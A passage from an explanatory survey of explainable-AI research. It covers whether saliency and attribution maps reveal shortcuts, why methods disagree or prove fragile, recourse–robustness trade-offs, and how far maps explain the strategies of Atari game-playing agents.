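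The first row shows that the maps can confirm the shortcut. The second shows that they also give false positives, because the tag stands out in the maps of a network that doesn't rely on it. On a dog-breed task, the normal network's gradient maps were more similar to the tag (0.76) than those of the network that relied on it (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from blank areas that the maps share. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a controlled study in which attribution methods mostly highlighted visually striking features, even ones absent from the training data.

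The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this user. This is clear for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps hardly differ between the two networks. The other methods' maps do differ, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare them with, and the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly at revealing it, even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

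Both research groups also asked people to judge networks using maps. In the 2020 study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 to 5. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. A shortcut is harder to catch than faults such as random weights in the top layer, because the predictions look fine. Participants firmly rejected networks with those other faults, mainly because the predictions were wrong.

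The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Warned or not, participants gave a network with a shortcut a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people slightly more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received both the warning and the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

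*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. LRP helped researchers find one such shortcut, a watermark on photographs of horses. But the user studies suggest that people can't rely on explanations to reveal them.

### Features that cancel noise

An answer key also requires a decision about what counts as a correct feature. Suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling noise in other features, make that decision difficult. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, build on a two-variable model that Haufe and colleagues described in 2014. Let s be a signal and n an unrelated source of noise:

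x₁ = a·s + d·n, x₂ = e·n, and the target is y = s

The linear model that recovers the signal exactly is

f = x₁/a − (d/(a·e)) · x₂ = s

With a = 1, d = 3 and e = 1, the perfect model is x₁ − 3x₂, so the feature unrelated to the target has three times the weight of the one with the signal. x₁ could be the level of a disease marker that normally differs between men and women, and x₂ the patient's sex. The model has to subtract this difference even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

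Wilming and colleagues regard highlighting x₂ as an error. They argue that people take a highlighted feature to be related to the target, so a method should highlight only features that are. They tested this on images of 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the two left corners and a distracting pattern in the two upper corners. SHAP, LIME and LRP all gave substantial scores to the upper right corner, which contained no signal. A method called Pattern did not. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the two-variable model is

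Cov(x₁, f) = a · Var(s), Cov(x₂, f) = e · Cov(n, s) = 0

One can argue instead that the model does use x₂, because its output, x₁ − 3x₂, falls by 3 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. Anyone who wants to know what happens when the instrument that records x₂ breaks needs a method that highlights x₂. Pattern can also make the reverse mistake of highlighting a feature the model ignores. Suppose a third feature is an exact copy of s and the model gives it a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output is still Var(s), the same as for x₁ when a = 1.

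*Explainable AI needs formalization* questions whether "using a feature" is the right description when the output is statistically independent of x₂. The disagreement is over which change to consider. Changing the recorded value of x₂ alone changes the output, but changing the noise by 1 changes x₂ by 1 and x₁ by 3, which leaves the output the same.

Either way, a high score for x₂ doesn't show why the model uses the feature. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing differences between the sexes from another feature. Telling these apart requires knowing the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses this problem for non-linear models, where a single covariance is not enough.

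### How far the results transfer

Kim and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their simple images will be even less effective on real tasks. The drop in performance on stadium backgrounds supports this, but different methods fail on different benchmarks. Guided Backpropagation did badly on SMERF's simple rules, did fairly well on CLEVR-XAI, and was the best method for confirming the hospital tag. Grad-CAM was adequate on SMERF's simple rules and came last on CLEVR-XAI. The best rule for LRP also varies between benchmarks. On CLEVR-XAI, the positive-only rule did best and using the ε rule throughout did very poorly. In the 2026 experiments on graphs with planted nodes, ε clearly beat the positive-only rule.

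Ordinary networks also rarely depend on only one feature. Zhou and colleagues simulated reliance on several features by raising r, so that the birds also helped predict the label. At r = 0.8, Shapley values assign the altered region at least 70% of the credit for a near-perfect network's accuracy, and this minimum falls as r rises. SHAP's attribution to the altered region declined as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

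They therefore recommend testing a method on a network whose reliance is known before using it to interpret a real network. A developer who worries about tags on X-rays, for example, would first use similar images to train a network that is guaranteed to rely on a tag, then check that the method highlights the tag. The false alarms in the hospital-tag experiment are a good reason to also check that the method doesn't highlight the tag when a network ignores it.

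## Can two honest maps of the same prediction disagree?

A developer who follows this advice may find that two attribution methods both highlight the tag but rank the features of a real prediction differently. Both methods may still be correct, because they may measure different things. A map can also change when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained, and the maps from before and after may both be correct.

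### Two methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 have often seen the methods disagree. They said methods disagree when they give different top features, a different order or different signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

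Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose method A explains a loan decision with the scores income +5, debt −4 and age +2, and method B gives income +3, age +2 and debt +1.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
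| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two orders | 0.5 |

They applied these measures to six methods on tabular data, text and images. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records of defendants labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Feature agreement was relatively high there, but the dataset has only seven features and they compared the top five. Two random lists of five of these features would share 71% of their entries on average.

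On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. This makes sense because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution.

The methods disagreed in the same way on logistic regression, which only converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. As with 3a + b, the gradient ranks the features by their weights alone, while the two contribution methods also use the features' values. Anyone can read this model's weights, so the disagreement can't come from a method misrepresenting how the model works.

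Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. In the earlier example of x² − x, the slope was positive and the Integrated Gradients score was negative, and both were correct. One of the data scientists described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first. But both explanations could be correct, so the difference between them is no reason to distrust the model.

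In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The most common reasons for a choice were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Measuring fidelity is better, but which method scores best also depends on the removal test, so users first have to decide what they want to know.

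*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between methods part of a model's training. This could help someone who can choose which model to use, but it doesn't help anyone decide which explanation of an existing model to use. Methods can also agree because they share a defect, such as a tendency to reproduce the edges in a photograph.

### Nearly identical inputs

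A single method can also give very different maps for two images that look the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. After small random changes to the images, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect, without changing the predicted label.

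The second derivative explains how this can happen. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the grid of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Now add a small ripple to a linear model:

f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin(100x₁)

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the gradient for x₁ is 1 + cos(100x₁), and the function's second derivative with respect to x₁ can be as large as 100. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.031 lowers its gradient from 2 to almost 0, while the gradient for x₂ stays at 1. This reverses the ranking of the two inputs, although the output rises by only about 0.03.

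ReLU networks have no curvature within each linear region, but their slopes jump at the boundaries. In the function that Srinivas and Fleuret used, moving from (0.99, 0.99) to (1.01, 1.01) changes the slopes for the two inputs from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1.

Photographs make the problem worse because they have many pixels. If every pixel moves by ε in the most effective direction, a weighted sum of the pixels changes by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, that is about 388ε. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single weighted sum passed through a curved function. Their example doesn't quite work, because all the gradient scores change by the same factor and the map looks the same after rescaling. Changing the ranking of the pixels requires at least two neurons with different weights.

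Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that the map of one image can even come to resemble the map of a completely different image. This was true of all six methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, and the network's output stayed almost constant. For the gradient, rescaled to length 1, they prove a limit on the change:

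change in the map ≤ largest curvature × distance

Both quantities refer to the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The limit applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β makes the function smoother. When Dombrowski and colleagues computed the maps with a small β, they largely recovered the original explanations.

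### Is the map or the network unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues say that the network is fragile, not the maps. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs. In the ripple example, the gradient at x₁ = 0 really is 2, and a developer who wants to know whether tiny input changes could disrupt the network's output needs to see it.

A doctor deciding where to take a biopsy wants to know what a diagnosis rests on, and a slope that holds only for invisible changes doesn't show that. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives both features a score of about 1. If x₁ rises from 0 to 0.1, the output rises by 0.095, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.1 and the plain gradient predicts 0.2. For a rise of 0.001, the gradient is almost exactly right and SmoothGrad predicts half the true change. So smoothing makes the scores more faithful for larger changes but less faithful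 for tiny ones. The softplus repair has a similar drawback, because it explains a rounded network instead of the one that made the prediction.

Contribution scores can be more stable than slopes. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100x₁), so the sine term changes the score by at most 0.01. This stability may help explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

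Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate unstable methods from unstable networks. They argue that a robustness score should compare only inputs that the network itself treats as similar. The inputs have to be close to each other, and the logits for the predicted class have to satisfy

|logit(x) − logit(x̃)| ≤ δ

For each image, they trained a generator to produce variants of this kind and measured the average distance between the variants' maps and the original map. They compared well-trained networks with badly trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older score, based on neighbouring training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

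The separation is less complete than this suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large δ, and allow a difference of 5 in their example images. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, so the network may be treating the two images quite differently. Equal logits don't guarantee equal computation either, as the experiments with tuned masks showed. The images that Dombrowski and colleagues found would also count as similar under this definition. They have little influence on the new score only because it averages over typical variants instead of taking the worst one.

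A robust method isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust. In experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Part of the difference in fidelity probably comes from their measure, which correlates the attribution scores with the effect of setting pixels to a baseline. Contribution methods, unlike SmoothGrad, are designed to predict that effect.

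### When correct advice has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. Recourse matters to people who want to change a model's decision by changing their own features. A method provides recourse if its scores always point in a direction that achieves the desired result within the person's reach, whenever such a direction exists. It is robust if its scores change continuously with the input.

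Their simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose someone can move x by at most 2 and needs to raise the output by at least 1. Moving 2 to the right raises it by 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Moving 2 to the left raises it by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75. Anyone below −0.75 therefore needs a negative score, and anyone above 0.75 needs a positive one. A continuous score must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

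A more practical example is based on a photo check that van Erven struggled with when applying for a Dutch transport card. The check accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would help. But the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the contrast.

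The theorem doesn't show how often a method fails. For x², the gradient is 2x, which fails to provide recourse only at x = 0. On a rescaled map, the suggested direction would still visibly reverse at that point, however small the original scores were. Other failures cover a wide range of inputs. The function e^(−x²) peaks at 0, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives a negative score everywhere else. For someone far to the right who wants to lower the output, the score points back towards the peak. The mistake is to read a contribution as a slope, and the guessing theorem relies on the same confusion.

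When an explanation is meant to help people change a decision, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse. They also suggest listing every direction that leads to the preferred outcome, so that the explanation doesn't have to switch abruptly between them. Some simple classifiers require no compromise. If the inputs with the preferred outcome form a convex region (one without dents or gaps), the direction to the nearest such input changes continuously.

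### Equally good models, opposite rankings

Retraining can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are nearly duplicates, such as two measurements of the size of a tumour. Each has a variance of 1, their correlation ρ is 0.99, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. Two possible models are

f = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and g = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

f and g each differ from the best model by half the difference between x₁ and x₂. This adds only 0.25 · 2(1 − ρ) = 0.005 to the mean squared error, which is 1 for the best model. So f and g are equally accurate and almost as good as possible, but f gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂, while g gives x₂ three times the weight of x₁.

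*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that in such a case no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it follows the order of that model's scores, stable if it is the same for all the equally good models, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. ("Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to the output.) A complete ranking has to put either x₁ or x₂ first, and stability requires the same order for both f and g. Putting x₁ first makes the ranking unfaithful to g, and putting x₂ first makes it unfaithful to f.

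The proof requires models that order the features differently, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee this. In a Lending Club loan dataset, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 was close to random, with a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained models.

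Sampling error in SHAP explains only part of the instability. Among 20 small neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When the researchers repeated the SHAP approximation 20 times for a single network, only 47 pairs did.

They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. In the introduction, they describe this as the "most important feature" changing, but they counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair of features changed order more than 10% of the time. Both features could be unimportant, and datasets with many features have more pairs that might change order.

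The impossibility does not apply to a single fixed network. A ranking of f's features by their scores in f is faithful, complete and the same each time it is computed. But the fact that f relies more on x₁ does not show that x₁ matters more for predicting the outcome, because g is equally good evidence for the opposite conclusion. This is a bigger concern for a scientist looking for the best predictor of a disease than for an engineer debugging one network. Auditors should worry too, since Fokkema and colleagues cite evidence that people can use explanations to hide a model's biases.

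The paper recommends averaging the scores of about 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between features. Averaging f and g gives each feature a weight of 1, which correctly shows that the data don't favour either. The paper recommends the same method for the letters in which American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing a loan. In its simulation, the top reason for 43% of refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging makes the letters consistent, but it can make them inaccurate. If the lender used f to refuse the loan, x₁ had three times the weight of x₂ in that decision, so a letter that reports a tie gives the wrong reason.

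## Can a saliency map show what a game-playing agent is trying to do?

Unlike a lender's model, which makes one decision about each applicant, a program that plays a video game, called an agent, makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what it sees next. Researchers have used saliency maps of single frames to explain such sequences, for instance by concluding that an agent is aiming at a gap in a wall. That conclusion is about a goal, but a saliency map only scores pixels for their part in one output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) still interprets high saliency on an aircraft's target as a sign of "the agent's precision and intent".

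### Maps of actions and maps of value

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a network so that its actions collect more reward, such as points. Most of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last few frames as input and computes a value Q(s, a) for every action. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic agent has two kinds of output instead. The actor gives each action a logit, and the agent chooses actions from these logits alone. The critic estimates V(s), the future reward to expect from state s.

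Jacobian saliency is the plain gradient of one of these outputs, such as ∂Q(s, a)/∂s. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still uses it, for both the value and the chosen action, to see which parts of the screen an agent responds to.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of agents hard to interpret, so they blurred one small region at a time. If I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it and M is a soft-edged spot around one point, the altered frame is

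I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The score of that point is half the squared change in the actor's logits, summed over all actions:

S = ½ Σₐ [logitₐ(I) − logitₐ(I′)]²

A separate map for the critic uses V in place of the logits. Squaring the changes removes their sign, and the sum can include changes that don't affect the choice of action. Suppose blurring the ball raises the logits for left, stay and right from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3. The probabilities of the three actions stay the same, but the ball gets a score of ½(9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5.

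In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018), the unit is a whole object. A program finds the objects in the frame, paints over each one with the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w marks a "good" object, one whose presence raises the predicted reward. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object maps belonged to each clip. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

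Q(s, a) is the value of the state plus the advantage of the action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual play, so a saliency map of Q mixes the two. Suppose the Q-values for left, stay and right are 50, 51 and 50, and hiding the score display would lower all three by 40. An occlusion map for "stay" would give the display an importance of 40, although hiding it wouldn't change the agent's move. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore separately measures how much a feature contributes to the choice of action, to the reward the agent can actually expect, and to the agent's estimate of that reward.

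### A tag, a pinball table and a tunnel

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case that saliency maps can reveal a network's strategy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to look for similar tricks in an image classifier and in DQN agents.

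The classifier was a Fisher vector model, which feeds statistics about small patches of an image into a linear model. On a standard set of photographs, it recognized horses about as well as a neural network, with an average precision of 80.5% against 81.6%. But its LRP maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognized the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

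They also sorted maps into clusters automatically and found that the network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding around the pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. In both cases, a map suggested a shortcut that nobody had been looking for, and an intervention confirmed it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test their conclusions about the game-playing agents in this way. In Video Pinball, the agent never used the flippers. It nudged the table gently enough to avoid a penalty and kept the ball rolling over a scoring switch. The maps showed no relevance on the flippers, but they did show relevance on a row of icons that changes each time the ball passes a certain switch. After the fourth pass, which earns an extra ball, the relevance moved to a switch on the other side of the table, and the agent took the ball there. They conclude that the agent was tracking its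 progress by the icons. Anyone with a record of the agent's actions can confirm the nudging, but the conclusion about the icons rests on the maps and watching the game. A direct test would be to change the icons early and see whether the agent leaves for the other side.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel at one side, so that the ball gets behind the wall and breaks many bricks without further help. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved copies of their agent at 200 points during training, made LRP maps of the same recorded frames for every copy, and measured

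r = (object's share of the relevance) / (object's share of the frame's area)

The ratio r is an object's share of the relevance divided by its share of the frame, so an object that covers 1% of the frame and gets 10% of the relevance has r = 10. Over six training runs, r rose first for the ball and then for the paddle. After 40 to 50 of the 200 stages, it also rose for the tunnel, and the researchers interpret this as the unfolding of strategic behaviour. The frames were the same each time, so the change must have come from the weights. A network with one layer fewer played worse than people do, and its maps never highlighted the tunnel.

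This is good evidence that training changed how the network responds to a tunnel, but weaker evidence that the agent was trying to make one. The maps explain Q-values, which Lapuschkin and colleagues report usually differ little between actions unless the ball is close to the paddle. Most of the relevance therefore explains why the state is valuable, and a finished tunnel predicts a lot of points whether or not the agent made it on purpose.

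The choice of LRP rules adds to the doubt. In all but the lowest layer, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only rule, whose maps barely depend on which output is being explained, so a map for "left" might look much like a map for "right". In the lowest layer, they used a rule that divides relevance by the squared weights and ignores brightness, because black pixels would otherwise get no relevance and an empty tunnel is black. But each filter in that layer covers 8 by 8 pixels, so relevance due to the bricks beside the tunnel can spread into it. Gradient maps of the same agents never highlighted the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues count this difference as an advantage of LRP, but without an intervention it could equally be a reason to doubt the LRP maps.

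| Conclusion | How Lapuschkin and colleagues supported it |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier recognizes horses by the tag | Maps, then removing the tag and adding it to a car |
| The network recognizes aeroplanes by the padding | Maps, then changing the padding |
| The Pinball agent counts its progress by the icons | Maps and watching the game |
| The Breakout agent plans to dig a tunnel | Maps during training and watching the game |

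Intervening on the Breakout agent's behaviour did reveal a flaw in its play. The agent normally made a random move 10% of the time. When it chose every move itself, it could lose a ball and never launch the next one, instead repeatedly choosing "right" with the paddle already at the edge of the screen. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked a deep understanding of the game, although they had earlier described its tunnelling as a kind of understanding.

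Greydanus and colleagues had also found a tunnel in their maps of an actor-critic agent, and they describe a "tunneling mode" that begins when the far left of the wall becomes salient. But that saliency was in the critic's map, while saliency in the actor's map became concentrated on the ball and paddle. The critic doesn't choose actions, so its map shows that the tunnel affected the predicted reward, not that it affected where the agent sent the ball.

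The researchers ran one controlled test. They added pixels to the frame that encoded an expert's move, trained one set of agents with these hints and another with random values in their place, and found that the saliency maps differed clearly between the two sets. The test shows that saliency maps can reveal reliance on a visible, planted feature, but it doesn't test the researchers' explanations of the agents' strategies.

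### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To see how common such untested explanations were, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited work on saliency for agents. They found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour.

| Number of claims | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
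| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the survey | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Proposing an explanation | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| With further experimental support | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Seventeen of the 46 claims come from a single paper, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of a few research groups, but the examples still make the problem clear. One claim is that an agent noticed a diver and mistook it for an enemy, and it's hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. In one of the three supported cases, maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorized its route. The researchers put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

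Atrey and colleagues propose stating every claim in a form that an experiment could contradict:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B

Here X is a set of things in the game, R is what the network is supposed to represent, and B is something the network does over many frames. For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. The experimenter then changes the game in a way that should keep the claim true and checks whether the saliency matches the prediction.

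The experimenters change the game's internal state rather than its pixels. Blurring or painting over part of a frame can produce a picture that the game would never draw, and the edit doesn't correspond to any particular change in the game. If they move an enemy in the game's memory, the game draws the new frame in the usual way. They did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters edit every object. The new frame can still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, an agent that always digs at the right edge will never have seen a tunnel in the middle.

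Atrey and colleagues also distinguish changes that preserve the concept being studied from "fat-hand" changes, which accidentally alter it. For example, mirroring the wall preserves the tunnel, but teleporting the player may change much more than its position.

They trained actor-critic agents on two games and made Jacobian, blur-based and object maps.

If the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, saliency should follow a tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel grew when the tunnel moved right and shrank when it moved left. They also mirrored the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, and in neither case did the high saliency reappear on the mirrored tunnel.

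In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to track its position along its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by a different amount in each case, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern.

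They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over 1,000 time steps. For the object maps, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance. They call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but in their table only the one for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). The p-values are probably too small, because the researchers calculated them as if successive moments of a game were independent. When an agent died early, they also set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could create a correlation by itself.

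Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies in Amidar were more salient when near the player, as they seemed to be, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. In the object maps, they found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When they moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blur-based maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed this relation, and only weakly (−0.126).

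Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it.

### Was the map wrong, or the story about it?

The tunnel experiment contradicts the story that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. Suppose a critic computes

V = 4 · (gap on the right) + 1 · (gap on the left)

where each bracket is 1 if the gap exists and 0 otherwise. Filling in the gap lowers V by 4 on the right and by 1 on the left, so a faithful map is asymmetric. Nothing in training requires a network to treat mirror images alike, and an agent that mostly digs on one side has little reason to learn about the other. Atrey and colleagues expect saliency to stay the same because a learned policy should treat equivalent situations alike, but that is a standard for a good agent and not a property of a correct map.

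Symmetric saliency wouldn't have shown that the agent aims at the tunnel either. A critic could give every gap the same value while the actor only kept the paddle under the ball. To test for aiming, an experimenter would have to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes there. The template includes this behaviour as B, but the tunnel experiment measured only saliency.

The score experiment did measure behaviour, and its result partly supports the maps. The agent played worse when the score display changed, so it depended on the score, as the maps had suggested. But the maps couldn't show how it would react to a different number. Blurring or hiding the display measures the effect of losing the information, and many different policies would show the same effect.

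These results also don't refute the conclusions about Lapuschkin and colleagues' Breakout agent. That agent was a DQN, and its maps came from LRP, whereas Atrey and colleagues studied an actor-critic agent and didn't use LRP. Agents trained by different algorithms may well differ in how they depend on a tunnel's position.

### Randomization and insertion tests on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested saliency maps from five methods on DQN agents, using 1,000 states from each of four games. The methods were occlusion, LIME, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, and SARFA. RISE averages over many random masks. SARFA counts only changes that are specific to the chosen action, and its inventors also applied it to chess.

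In the parameter randomization test, maps from the blur method depended little on the weights of the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all of them largely solved the problem. The formula explains why. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer by a grid of weights W. If blurring changes the hidden layer by Δh, the score is ½‖W Δh‖². With m actions and random weights of variance σ² centred on zero, this is on average

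½ · m · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

With random output weights, the map shows on average how strongly each region affects the hidden layer, regardless of how that region affects the choice of action. The trained agent's map will look similar unless the trained weights amplify hidden-layer changes in some directions more than others.

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, uncovering 84 pixels at a time in order of saliency. They hid pixels behind either black or random colours, and measured either the Q-value, to represent the state's value, or the advantage of the chosen action. For Ms. Pac-Man, the areas under the curves were as follows, with higher numbers for better maps:

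| Method | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black, occlusion did best on value and SARFA did best on advantage. Huber and colleagues found that the other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. This fits the earlier example, in which the display affected the value of the state but not the choice of move. With random colours, several methods did worse than a random map. When occlusion used grey patches instead of black ones, it was the best method for value with random colours in three of the four games, but with black it did about as badly as a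 random map. As with photographs, a good result depends partly on how well the method matches the test.

No benchmark yet supplies the correct saliency map for an agent. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the console so that software can trace gradients from the joystick through every byte of memory to the screen. The rebuilt console matches an existing emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test attribution methods on a complex system with a known mechanism, but that system is the console, not the network playing on it.

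### Checking the story against behaviour

More recent studies use maps to form a hypothesis and then change the game to test it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracked the total LRP relevance on each object through training. In Breakout, DQN and a related algorithm ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, while two actor-critic algorithms ended with about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and the related algorithm lost nearly all their reward, while the actor-critic agents played as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

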